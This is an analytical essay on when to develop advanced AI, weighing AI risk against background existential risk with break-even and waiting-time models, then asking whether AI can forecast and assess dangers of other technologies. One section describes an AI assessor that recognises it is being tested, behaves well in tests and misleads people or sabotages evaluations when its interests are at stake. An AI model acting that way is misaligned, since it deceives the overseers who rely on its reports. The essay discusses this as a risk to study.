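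The most recent figures come from a May and June 2026 survey described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The survey asked about a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years, which is much less severe than extinction. If AI progresses rapidly by 2030, the median expert expects a 15% chance of such a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, and a 10% chance of one related to AI. If progress is slow, the median forecast for an AI-related catastrophe is 2%, and AI accounts for about 30% of the total risk.

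The table applies Beckstead's formula to each set of estimates. The period in the first row is his 85 years, from 2015 to 2100. In the other rows, it runs from when people made the estimate to the date it covers.

| Estimate | AI risk | Other risk | Years | Other risk avoided by one year (points) | Break-even increase for one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 conference | 5% | 14% | 85 | 0.16 | 3.3% |
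| Ord, 2020 | 10% | 6.7% | 100 | 0.07 | 0.7% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% | 0.62% | 78 | 0.008 | 2.1% |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | 3% | 3% | 78 | 0.04 | 1.3% |
| 2026 experts, slow AI progress (catastrophe) | 2% | 4.7% | 74 | 0.06 | 3.2% |
| 2026 experts, rapid AI progress (catastrophe) | 10% | 5% | 74 | 0.07 | 0.7% |

With Ord's figures, Beckstead's illustration gives the opposite answer, that waiting lowers total risk. If 20 years of research would halve AI risk from 10% to 5%, each year of waiting would cut AI risk by an average of 0.25 percentage points and add only 0.07 points of risk from other sources.

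The experts in the tournament thought extinction was six times as likely as the superforecasters did, but the two groups' break-even increases are fairly close. The formula depends on the ratio between the risks, and forecasters who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for pandemics and nuclear war. People who disagree about how dangerous the world is may therefore agree about how much extra AI risk would make speeding up AI development a mistake.

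The "other risk" column is less reliable than it looks, because most rows come from subtracting one median from another. Superforecasters also gave separate forecasts for nuclear war, pathogens and natural disasters, which add up to only 0.09%, compared with the 0.62% that subtraction gives. Using the smaller figure lowers their break-even increase from 2.1% to 0.3%. The gap may reflect dangers the forecasters weren't asked about, or inconsistency in their answers. Adding up Ord's separate estimates for other future technologies, as McAleese does, has the opposite effect. It gives 8%, which would raise the break-even increase from 0.7% to 0.8%.

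A forecast of extinction from AI by 2100 includes the possibility that nobody builds advanced AI by then, but someone deciding whether to speed up development needs to know the risk if it is built. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters raised their median from 0.225% to 1% when they assumed that AI able to replace human labour arrives by 2070, and experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. If the background risk stays the same, these higher estimates lower the break-even increase to about 0.8% for superforecasters and 0.6% for experts.

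Forecasters may also have expected AI to arrive later than it will. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a survey in which the median expert predicted that the best AI system would score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. People who underestimate AI progress may well also underestimate the risk from AI this century.

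AI researchers' estimates of the risk from AI vary widely. Portfolio's Hungarian article *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes a survey that the research group AI Impacts ran in December 2024. The median researcher gave a 10% chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, up from 5% the year before. Only about one in ten of the researchers invited replied. According to the commentator Richard Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, a quarter of the answers were 1% or lower and another quarter were 25% or higher. If background risk is 0.07 percentage points a year, as Ord's figures imply, the break-even increase for one year is about 7% at an AI risk of 1%, and less than 0.3% at an AI risk of 25%.

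Well-known individuals mostly give estimates towards the upper end. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10% to 20% (Axios, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, 2026). Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts it above 10% within the next decade (Los Angeles Times, *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, 2026).

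The wording of a question can also greatly change the estimates. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the risk of extinction as odds instead of a percentage, their estimates were about a million times lower. An employee of the institute expects wording to affect experts and superforecasters less, because they are more used to such questions, but the tournament did not test this. The experts were also not a random sample, since about 42% of them had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which takes existential risk unusually seriously.

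### How long to wait

Beckstead's formula compares two arrival dates, but finding the best date requires an assumption about how AI risk falls while people prepare.

Let d be the background hazard rate, and let r be the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe if people deploy it at time t. Assume that safety work lowers r by a constant proportion s each year, starting from r₀. To come through safely, humanity has to survive until t and then survive the deployment. The probability of both is:

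P = e^(−dt) × (1 − r), where r = r₀ × e^(−st)

Waiting a little longer makes AI safer at a rate of s × r. It also exposes humanity to background risk, at a cost of d × (1 − r). The factor 1 − r is there because surviving the wait is no use if the AI then causes a catastrophe anyway. Humanity should wait as long as the benefit is larger than the cost, and deploy when they are equal:

s × r = d × (1 − r), which gives r = d / (s + d)

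If AI risk falls by 10% a year and background risk is 0.1% a year, the threshold is 0.001/0.101, or about 1%. A system that starts at 10% risk takes about 23 years to reach that threshold. Deploying it immediately would give humanity a 90% chance of survival, and waiting 23 years would raise that to 96.7%. Most of the improvement comes in the first ten years, after which the chance of survival would be 95.4%.

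If background risk is 1% a year, the threshold is about 9%, and the best time to deploy the same system is after only about one year. Waiting that year raises the chance of survival by less than a tenth of a percentage point. A much longer wait would be a serious mistake, since the chance of survival would fall to about 79% after 23 years.

The table shows the threshold and the wait for a system that starts at 10% risk.

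| Yearly fall in AI risk | Threshold if d = 0.1% | Wait | Threshold if d = 1% | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.3% | 11 years | 3.2% | 4 years |
| 10% | 1.0% | 23 years | 9.1% | 1 year |
| 3% | 3.2% | 38 years | 25% | none |
| 1% | 9.1% | 10 years | 50% | none |
| 0.5% | 17% | none | 67% | none |

Up to a point, slower safety progress means it is best to delay advanced AI for longer, because reaching an acceptable risk takes more time. If progress is too slow, waiting isn't worthwhile at all. Someone who thinks safety research is almost useless before advanced AI exists therefore has a reason to hurry, even if they think AI is very dangerous.

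Beckstead's comparison is a special case of the threshold rule. For a one-year change, his break-even increase is approximately d/r, and a more exact value is d × (1 − r)/r. With the 2008 figures, the correction only lowers the break-even increase from 3.29% to 3.13%. The correction grows with the estimated risk from AI, and at a risk of 50% it halves the break-even increase.

The rule may overstate the case for hurrying in two ways. First, it considers only whether waiting slightly longer would help. If safety research is stuck but a breakthrough is likely in five years, waiting could be right even if the next year brings no progress. Second, the rule assumes a constant background hazard that only AI can end. Humanity would then be certain to die out eventually without AI, so if safety work achieved nothing, the rule would favor deploying a system with a 99% chance of killing everyone. Deploying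 that system would be much harder to justify if wealth or better government could also reduce the hazard, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect.

### Actors who fear for themselves

Governments and companies also face threats that would destroy them but leave humanity alive, such as a government's defeat by a nuclear rival. If a government faces a 1% yearly chance of its own destruction, its background hazard is 1%, even if the yearly chance of human extinction is only 0.1%. Its threshold is therefore about 9%, while humanity's is about 1%.

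With AI risk starting at 10% and falling by 10% a year, the government deploys after about one year. Humanity's chance of survival is then about 91%, compared with 96.7% if the government waited 23 years. The government judges its own chances correctly, but it deploys early because AI offers it protection from its rival and most of the people endangered by the deployment live elsewhere.

This can make a partial improvement in safety backfire. If a new safety technique lowers a system's risk from 12% to 8%, a government that expects the threat from its rival to last would deploy the system immediately. Without the technique, it would have waited almost three years for the risk to fall to 9%. If the threat had passed in that time, the government could have kept waiting until the system was much safer.

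The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports a survey of American national security professionals, including former Under Secretaries and retired senior officers. Most judged the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe to be at or above what they would tolerate for the sake of global AI leadership. So fear of a rival does not make everyone willing to accept any level of risk, although the respondents do not necessarily decide government policy.

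Individuals may also accept more risk than humanity should, because they will otherwise die of something else. Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

### Other effects of the date

McAleese compares the same two risks with different numbers. He guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research lowers this by about one percentage point. Using Ord's figures, he puts state risk from nature, nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage at about 0.003% a year. On these estimates, a year's delay removes about 300 times as much risk as it adds. If these state risks were the only dangers besides AI, McAleese thinks humanity could wait a thousand years without accumulating much risk from them.

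He considers future technologies such as engineered pathogens a much better reason to hurry, and suggests that accelerating AI might reduce total risk if they turn out to be more dangerous than AI. But whether to wait another year depends on how much risk that year would add and remove, not on the two totals. Spread over a century, the 8% risk from other technologies is only 0.08 percentage points a year, while he expects a year of research to remove a full percentage point. By his numbers, a year's delay would remove about twelve times as much risk as it adds.

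McAleese argues that estimating research progress to within a factor of ten is good enough because existential risks differ so much in size. That precision is enough for the 300-fold comparison but not for the twelvefold one, where research that achieved a tenth as much as estimated would barely offset the risk from waiting.

How long humanity should wait also depends on how AI risk declines. If the risk falls by one percentage point every year, humanity should wait 50 years, until none remains. If research instead removes 2% of the remaining risk each year, which also starts at one point a year, the wait is more than 120 years, until about 4% remains. McAleese assumed a linear decline because he guessed that growing numbers of researchers, and work more relevant to the systems being built, would offset diminishing returns. However, the last few points may be harder to remove than the first.

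The date AI arrives also affects conditions that none of these formulas include. McAleese thinks a war between great powers, or seriously worse relations between them, could increase technological competition and make agreements on AI safety harder to reach. Beckstead similarly suggests that developers are more likely to put safety before speed in calm periods. Delay gives researchers more time, but it could also mean that AI arrives in a hostile decade instead of a peaceful one. The speed of progress could also change which country or organisation develops AI first.

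Genetically enhanced human intelligence would give people a reason to delay AI. McAleese accepts that enhanced researchers would speed up AI as well as safety work, but he expects safety to benefit more, because aligning a superintelligence may require foresight and mathematical ability, while trial and error may be enough to build one. This is speculative, and he notes that if AI progress is fast, the first enhanced researchers would probably arrive too late to help.

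### Dangers that would come later anyway

Beckstead's model spreads background risk evenly over the century, which he listed as one of the model's limitations. According to *Extinction of the human species*, a scholarly review, further breakthroughs are likely to make more devastating weapons possible. If so, background risk is lower now than it will be later.

Getting AI a year sooner removes the background risk of the year just before it would otherwise have arrived, which may be quite different from the average. Suppose the yearly background risk starts at zero in 2015 and rises steadily until 2100, adding up to the 14 points in Beckstead's model. The yearly risk is then about 0.06 points in 2030 and 0.25 points in 2080. The break-even increase would be 1.2% if AI were due in 2030 and 5% if it were due in 2080.

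Some forecasts of risk are very uneven over time. Tournament superforecasters put the chance of extinction through nuclear war at 0.001% by 2030 and 0.074% by 2100, which makes an average year after 2050 about ten times as dangerous as one before 2030. Their forecasts for a nuclear war that kills more than 10% of humanity are much more even, at 0.5% by 2030 and 4% by 2100. Spreading the risk evenly over the years therefore matches their forecasts more closely for a nuclear catastrophe than for extinction.

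A new technology can make the effect of timing even more abrupt. Beckstead gives the example of atomically precise manufacturing, an advanced form of nanotechnology, arriving in 2060. Moving AI's arrival from 2050 to 2049 would not reduce the nanotechnology risk, because AI would come first either way, but moving it from 2061 to 2059 could avoid the entire risk of the transition to nanotechnology.

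Nobody knows when AI or the dangerous technology will arrive, so the expected reduction in risk from having AI one year sooner is the chance that the dangerous technology would have arrived in that year, multiplied by the risk it would have brought. With a 2% chance of arrival that year and a 5% chance of catastrophe, the reduction is 0.1 percentage points. If AI is likely to come before most of the other dangerous inventions, speeding it up further would reduce risk very little.

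Researchers increasingly expect AI to come early. According to Portfolio, they gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061 in the 2016 AI Impacts survey, and by 2042 in the 2024 one. But the answer depends heavily on the wording. When asked about automating every occupation, researchers gave a date of 2098.

### Risks that affect each other

All these calculations treat background risk and AI risk as independent, but the same failures of government could make both worse. If the worlds most likely to suffer a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic are also the most likely to mishandle AI, earlier AI raises the chance of survival by somewhat less than the calculations imply. For example, humanity might be equally likely to be in a world with no risk or in one with 0.2% background risk a year and 20% AI risk. The average background risk would then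 be 0.1% a year, and the average AI risk 10%. Removing a year of background risk would raise the chance of survival by 0.09 percentage points if the risks were independent, but by only 0.08 in this example.

A disaster could add more existential risk indirectly, by making AI more dangerous, than it does by threatening extinction directly. If each year brings a 1% chance of a great-power war, and such a war would add 5 percentage points to the risk from AI, then waiting a year adds 0.05 points on top of the extinction risk from the war itself. That is half as much as a background hazard of 0.1% would add. These figures are invented, but they show that the possibility of war could be a reason not to wait even if McAleese is right that nuclear war adds very little direct existential risk.

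### Danger that AI would leave behind

Beckstead assumed that safe AI would end all other danger, but doubted that it would. He suggested that AI might greatly reduce the threat from biological weapons, while nuclear weapons could remain very destructive. If AI removes only a fraction f of the background risk, the break-even increase is f × k / (N × R). If AI removes half of the background risk instead of all of it, Beckstead's figure for one year falls from 3.3% to 1.6%.

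In the threshold rule, d becomes the part of the hazard rate that AI would remove. If background risk is 0.1% a year and AI removes half of it, the threshold falls from 1% to 0.5%, and the system that starts at 10% risk should be delayed 30 years instead of 23.

The 2026 survey is weak evidence of what experts expect. Its medians imply a non-AI catastrophe risk of about 5% by 2100 if AI progress is rapid and about 4.7% if it is slow. If the experts thought powerful AI would soon protect the world from other catastrophes, the first figure should be well below the second. But combining medians like this is rough, and the rapid scenario describes AI that matches or surpasses the best humans, which may be less capable than the superintelligence Bostrom and McAleese have in mind.

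AI risk and background risk can be hard to separate. Some respondents to the Forecasting Research Institute survey argued that a catastrophe without AI is difficult to imagine, because AI is becoming involved in every route to one. Others treated the main non-AI dangers as substantial risks in their own right. Even if two people agree on how likely a pandemic designed with AI's help is, the one who counts it as AI risk will get a higher AI share, and so a lower break-even increase, than the one who counts it as background risk.

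## Whether AI can assess the dangers of other technologies

People hope that AI will help protect us by advising us which other inventions are dangerous. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, writes that an aligned superintelligence could "advise us on the likely consequences of world-scale decisions" and counter new bioweapons or other emerging dangers. He does not say that AI is better placed to do this than any other technology, but that claim follows fairly naturally from his definition of superintelligence, which implies that it would be the best judge of new inventions.

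An aligned superintelligence could not advise anyone on whether to create it, because it would exist only after humanity had done so and survived. Any AI advice on that decision has to come from weaker systems. The essay *AI for AI safety* proposes using AI labour for "risk evaluation", which includes forecasting how dangerous a given kind of AI development would be.

Assessing a technology involves foreseeing what people might do with it, estimating how likely and how bad the harm would be, testing the doubtful points, and getting a government or company to act on the result. AI systems have become very good at one part of this, estimating the probability of well-defined events in the next few months.

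### Foreseeing uses

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a problem now known as the *Collingridge dilemma*. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but cannot tell what its effects will be. By the time the effects are clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

AI could most plausibly help with the lack of information. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a trial of a forecasting system built by the company FutureSearch. Some philanthropists had started a project to end respiratory infections, and the blogger asked how likely the US rate of colds was to halve by 2040. The system estimated 7% within five minutes. Its reasons included that more than 200 viruses cause colds, that clinical trials would leave little time for mass use, and that few people would keep using a nasal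 spray to avoid a mild illness.

This technology assessment is quite sensible and took few resources, although nobody can check its accuracy until 2040. But the blogger had already chosen both the technology and the outcome to ask about. Hidden dangers are harder to assess because nobody has thought to ask about them. A better calculation could have helped with the Castle Bravo bomb test only if somebody had first doubted that one isotope of lithium was irrelevant.

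Toby Shevlane, a cofounder of the forecasting company Mantic, says the most advanced models can also come up with their own questions about the future, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*. That could help with hidden dangers, but forecasting competitions score answers to questions that the organisers choose, so they provide no evidence that AI would find the right questions. People themselves have a poor record at finding them. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Anticipatory AI Ethics* argues that it is hard to say anything well grounded and falsifiable about the future, except about very broad trends or narrowly quantifiable subjects.

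Knowing about a technology's dangers sooner leaves more time to act before it becomes entrenched, although it does not make the technology easier to control. Suppose a technology takes ten years to become entrenched and its dangers take eight years to become clear. Governments then have two years to act. If AI halves the time it takes to recognise the dangers, they have six. But if AI also helps the technology spread so fast that it becomes entrenched in three years, the warning comes a year too late. Collingridge's remedy was to develop technologies in small steps and keep them flexible, so that people could learn from mistakes while they were still easy to correct. Faster deployment would make this harder, even though faster learning would help.

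### Estimating probabilities

The best evidence on AI forecasting comes from ForecastBench, an ongoing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Some of its questions come from prediction markets, and others are about how real-world data, such as a share price, will change. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

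The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that superforecasters beat the best model in an early round, scoring 0.081 to its 0.101 (lower is better). The institute's later update, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, projected that AI would catch up in November 2026. It seems to have done so a few months earlier. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. On market questions, which often require judgement about one-off events, Cassi's system ranked slightly higher than the superforecaster median.

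However, the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, was sceptical of earlier claims of parity. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) points out that four DeepMind models ranked above superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard in March, but only one still did in April.

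Dominus (2026) raises a more serious problem in *The Copier Line*. ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price for each market question. By August 2026 the benchmark had tested 527 forecasters. Of those with enough results to judge, 442 did worse than the price they had been given, and none clearly beat it after Dominus allowed for the number of tests. Someone assessing an unfamiliar technology will usually have no such price to start from.

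In early 2026, the forecasting website Metaculus compared people with AI on 99 questions. It combined the forecasts of ten professional forecasters into one team and those of leading bots into another. The bot team scored −1.25, where zero means equal performance, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. In four earlier comparisons, listed in *AI forecasting in 2026*, the bots had scored between −8.9 and −20.0 without any clear improvement, so the change was sudden. Individually, nine of the ten professionals still finished above every bot.

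On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs finished second and fifth. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* notes that the human entrants were not necessarily the best in the world, and that the contest covers only four months. Forecasts over several years matter more for a new technology, and competent AI forecasters are too new for such forecasts to have been tested properly.

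A government deciding whether to permit a technology also needs a conditional forecast, such as how likely a pandemic would be if it allowed certain experiments. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year ago and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead. For example, pandemics might be more likely in years when governments fund virology laboratories only because governments fund them when an outbreak seems close. Researchers at the institute are studying this problem with Freeciv, a strategy game, because they can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

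AI itself has been especially hard to forecast. According to Astral Codex Ten, leading human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, perhaps because they rely on past rates of change. Some experts think these errors are one large mistake, because AI capabilities tend to improve together. Either way, the errors matter for assessing other technologies, because the danger of a biological technique may depend on how much AI can help the person using it.

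Forecasting contests also reveal little about how well forecasters estimate very small probabilities, which matter most for existential risk. If an event has a true probability of 0.1%, a forecaster who says 1% does worse than one who says 0.1% by an average of only about 0.00008 Brier points per question. That is about 1/250 of the gap that once separated the best AI from superforecasters. An AI system could therefore match superforecasters on every leaderboard and still be wrong about background risk by a factor of ten. In the earlier waiting-time example, a tenfold rise in that risk cut the best wait from 23 years to one.

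### Testing

When a forecast is too uncertain to act on, somebody has to investigate. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents can investigate questions in AI research. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, along with six days, $3,000 in credits for running the AI model, separate computing power for experiments, and web access. The researchers who wrote those papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

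They rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and had suggested ideas similar to the human researchers' own. But they dropped the best ideas after small, weak tests. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five. Both left more than half of their credits unused.

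The other agent's mistake would be especially dangerous in a safety assessment. It was looking for signals inside a type of AI model that would show when new data differed from the data the model was suited to. After six statistics failed to help, it concluded that the model's internals offered no advantage. Viet Nguyen, one of the reviewers, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. An assessor that reasoned the same way about a new pathogen might try a few ways of making it spread, fail, and report that it was harmless.

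Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results, and the agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence contradicted them. AI reviewers also noticed many of the flaws that the human experts later raised, including that a general conclusion was drawn from only six statistics. However, the reviewers listed serious flaws alongside minor ones, and the agents usually responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. Since both papers were bad, the experiment could not show whether the AI reviewers recognised poor research or would have rejected anything.

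Two papers are a small sample, and the human reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were reading. A repeat of one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different supporting software produced similar failures, which makes it less likely that one model or program caused the failures. The researchers plan further tests with newer models. AI research may also be an unusually easy subject for AI agents, because all the experiments run on computers. Testing a chemical or a pathogen requires laboratory work, and the results may take weeks.

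### Getting someone to act

AI has made forecasts much cheaper. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the AI forecasting company FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes, according to the Hindustan Times. Officials could ask about hundreds of technologies instead of a handful. Hedge funds, which can profit from a good forecast almost immediately, have been the quickest buyers so far, but Hürriyet Daily News reports that Mantic, another AI forecasting company, has also worked for the British government.

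Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, suggests that using forecasts may now be harder than producing them. An official who is given a probability still has to decide what to do about it. Officials may also lack the authority to stop a technology, or may fear, as the leaders of the Manhattan Project did, that a rival will continue with it.

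AI might persuade more people to act. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In one, elite debaters argued for British policies that they had chosen and researched in advance. The debaters raised people's agreement by 8.3 percentage points, and AI raised it by 4.6 points more. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for a charity.

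An AI's skill at persuasion would help a false warning or assurance about as much as a true one. Across the experiments on attitudes, persuasiveness depended strongly on how many factual claims a speaker made, and less on how many were accurate. Participants were hardly more likely to suspect a partner of lying when more of its claims were false. An official therefore can't tell much about whether an AI's safety assessment is right from how convincing it is.

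AI's advantage disappeared when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a person. Officials could therefore ask for brief written assessments and have someone else check each claim. The effects also faded, from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points when Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again five to ten months later. But this fading may not help if a government makes an irreversible decision the same week. The participants were paid volunteers, and experienced officials might be harder to persuade.

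### Fifty false alarms

Even an accurate assessor would raise many false alarms if ruinous technologies are rare. Suppose that 1 new technology in 1,000 is ruinous, and that an AI assessor is right 95% of the time about both ruinous and harmless technologies. Among 1,000 technologies, it will correctly flag the ruinous one with a probability of 0.95. It will also wrongly flag 5% of the 999 harmless ones, or about 50. The expected total is:

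0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 999 = 0.95 + 49.95 ≈ 51

Each flagged technology therefore has about a 1.9% chance of being ruinous. To stop one ruinous technology, society would have to hold back about 50 harmless ones, which might include vaccines or other protective inventions.

Holding back everything the assessor flags could still be worthwhile. A technology it clears has only about a 1 in 19,000 chance of being ruinous, compared with 1 in 1,000 before the assessment. The policy is justified if a ruinous technology does more than about 53 times as much harm as losing an average harmless one, and an existential catastrophe would easily meet that condition. But each technology the government blocked would have a 98% chance of being harmless, so its inventor would have good reason to object or to move to another country.

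Society could reduce false alarms by holding back only the technologies that several assessors flag. The table shows what would happen if each assessor were right 95% of the time and their mistakes were independent.

| Assessors that must all flag a technology | Expected number held back per 1,000 | Chance that one held back is ruinous | Chance of missing a ruinous one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51 | 1.9% | 5% |
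| 2 | 3.4 | 27% | 10% |
| 3 | 1.0 | 87% | 14% |

With three assessors, society would hold back almost no harmless technologies but would miss about one in seven ruinous ones. It is usually better to use the first assessor to decide which technologies to study further, and to delay those only until the study is complete. This requires people to wait, and they are least likely to be willing to when they are racing each other.

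Independence is also hard to achieve. If all three assessors were copies of one model and made identical mistakes, the second and third would add nothing, and society would still hold back 51 technologies. Different systems can disagree, but then somebody has to decide which to believe. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, both agents consulted several outside AI reviewing tools and gave too much weight to the most lenient one, which recommended accepting some early drafts.

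### Reasons to distrust the assessor

The 95% in this example is invented, and nobody can measure the real figure for technologies that could end civilisation. An assessor would have to judge 59 known cases correctly in a row before anyone could be 95% confident that it was right at least 95% of the time. Humanity does not have 59 such technologies to test it on. Smaller disasters could be used instead, but their outcomes may already be in the model's training data. If governments hold back everything the assessor flags, they will rarely learn which of its warnings were false.

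Good test results are less reassuring if an AI system can recognise that it is being tested, because it might then behave differently than in real use. This ability is called *evaluation awareness*. Kirgis and colleagues told their agents that they were being evaluated, and say that hiding this from capable models is becoming infeasible. They accept that telling the agents could have affected the results. In the worst case, an AI assessor with goals of its own would answer accurately in tests but give misleading answers when a decision affected its interests. *AI for AI safety* lists evaluation failures and selective sabotage by AI among its main concerns about relying on AI labour for safety.

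Forecasting is less exposed to this problem than most kinds of testing. A question about next month's events can look the same whether it comes from a benchmark or a government ministry, and nobody knows the outcome when the system answers. An AI assessor could still behave well on thousands of small questions and then mislead people on the most important one.

Companies that develop AI also have a financial interest in how well their systems appear to perform. They can submit many AI-written papers to conferences and publicise only those that reviewers accept. They may also publicise a result without fully documenting it. In July 2026, OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that GPT-5.6 Sol's 81-page system card, which describes its tests and safeguards, does not mention this. The conflict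 of interest would be greatest if a company's AI were assessing the danger of building its successor.

Outside tests such as ForecastBench avoid some of these problems, because the company does not choose the questions or the scoring. Governments could also rely more on narrow tools. Software that compares orders for synthetic DNA with the genes of known pathogens does one checkable task, so testers can submit dangerous sequences and count how many it catches. A narrow tool is also unlikely to have broader goals or to persuade anyone to do anything. But it works best on dangers that people already recognise, and the case for an AI assessor depends heavily on finding dangers they have missed.

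### Stronger models or wider use

If existing systems can do most of the useful assessment, needing AI to assess dangers is a weak reason to hurry its development. Existing systems seem to be good enough for short-term forecasting. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winning bot in the Metaculus Cup, estimates that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. He beat four companies that had together raised more than $15 million. The *FutureEval forecasting bot maker survey*, based on 39 developers in an earlier Metaculus tournament, concludes that when everyone uses leading models, the software around the model makes a much larger difference.

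These bots still depend on models that other companies spent enormous sums developing. The best model's Brier score on ForecastBench improved from 0.117 to 0.102 between October 2024 and October 2025, so faster development of leading models has probably brought better forecasts sooner. But Astral Codex Ten estimates that general-purpose models are only about six months behind specialised forecasting systems. Building better forecasting software can therefore bring better forecasts about half a year sooner, without faster development of the underlying models. Forethought suggests that preparing data and removing barriers to adoption could bring forward other protective applications.

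Stronger models may do better at open-ended testing. The agents that failed to answer the research questions had plenty of time and money left, so larger budgets alone would probably not have helped. They lacked judgement about when a question was settled, and stronger models might have more of it. Better supporting software might also help, as many of the researchers' collaborators suggested. Stronger models would help less with getting people to act, because the obstacles there are mostly authority, incentives and trust. Even AI's persuasive power seems to depend less on model size than on how many facts the model presents, according to the review of earlier experiments in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026).

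These limits reduce the share of background risk that assessment could remove. Suppose that AI recognised 60% of the danger in time, that governments acted on half of its warnings, and that each response halved the danger it addressed. Assessment would remove 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 15%, of the background risk. If that risk is 0.1% a year, having the assessor one year sooner would avoid 0.015 percentage points of risk. If the risk from AI is 10%, hurrying for this reason would lower total risk only if it kept the AI risk below 10.015%. If wider use of existing systems could provide two-thirds of this protection, the gain from hurrying would fall to 0.005 points.

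## How faster AI brings both dangers and protections forward

An AI system that can assess new technologies can probably also help people invent them. Faster research can start a *cascade*, in which one discovery leads to several more, some useful and some dangerous. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, gives the example of quantum mechanics, which helped bring about semiconductors and much of modern molecular biology, but also nuclear weapons. Nielsen doubts that anyone could have had the benefits without the danger.

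A small change in how many others each invention leads to can greatly change the total number of inventions. If each invention leads to 0.8 others on average, a single one eventually results in an average of 1/(1 − 0.8), or five, counting itself. If AI helps researchers pursue more leads and the average rises to 0.9, the total is ten. If the shares of dangerous and protective inventions stay the same, the expected number of each doubles.

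In this example, AI adds inventions that people would never have made without it. But it might only bring forward inventions that they would have made anyway. AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from catastrophic tools* makes the case that even this would be dangerous, because threats to humanity are worse if they come sooner. It also gives the counterargument that AI should speed up the work of reducing those threats. Which effect is larger depends on how much AI speeds up each kind of work.

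### A century of progress in a decade

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (March 2025) estimates how fast the cascade could go. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. The paper calculates that AI research effort could grow about 25-fold a year, because each year the computing power for running AI grows about 2.5-fold and each unit of it does about ten times as much work as the year before. This growth makes little difference while AI does very little of the world's research, but that stage would be short. If AI did 1% as much research as people, it would do about a quarter as much a year later and about six times as much a year after that.

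Progress grows more slowly than research effort, because the easy discoveries run out and researchers duplicate each other's work. Allowing for both, the paper estimates that research effort would have to grow about 600-fold over ten years to produce as much progress as a century at recent rates. In its conservative scenario, effort grows fivefold a year after AI matches human researchers, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. The need for experiments and equipment would slow research down, so the paper raises the requirement to 10,000-fold. It still concludes that a century of progress in under a decade is more likely than not.

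That margin may be smaller than it looks. The allowance for experiments is an assumption, and more thinking can't shorten a two-year clinical trial to a week. AI also has to match human researchers first, which the paper predicts will happen within two decades. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested in 2026 could do the engineering for a research project but abandoned good ideas too early.

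Progress would also be uneven. The paper predicts the largest gains in fields that depend on reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computational biology, and smaller ones in fields that need slow experiments, such as drug development. It notes that a century's worth of progress could occur even if medicine made none. This supports the estimate but is bad for safety, because the world could get new weapons long before medicines to counter them.

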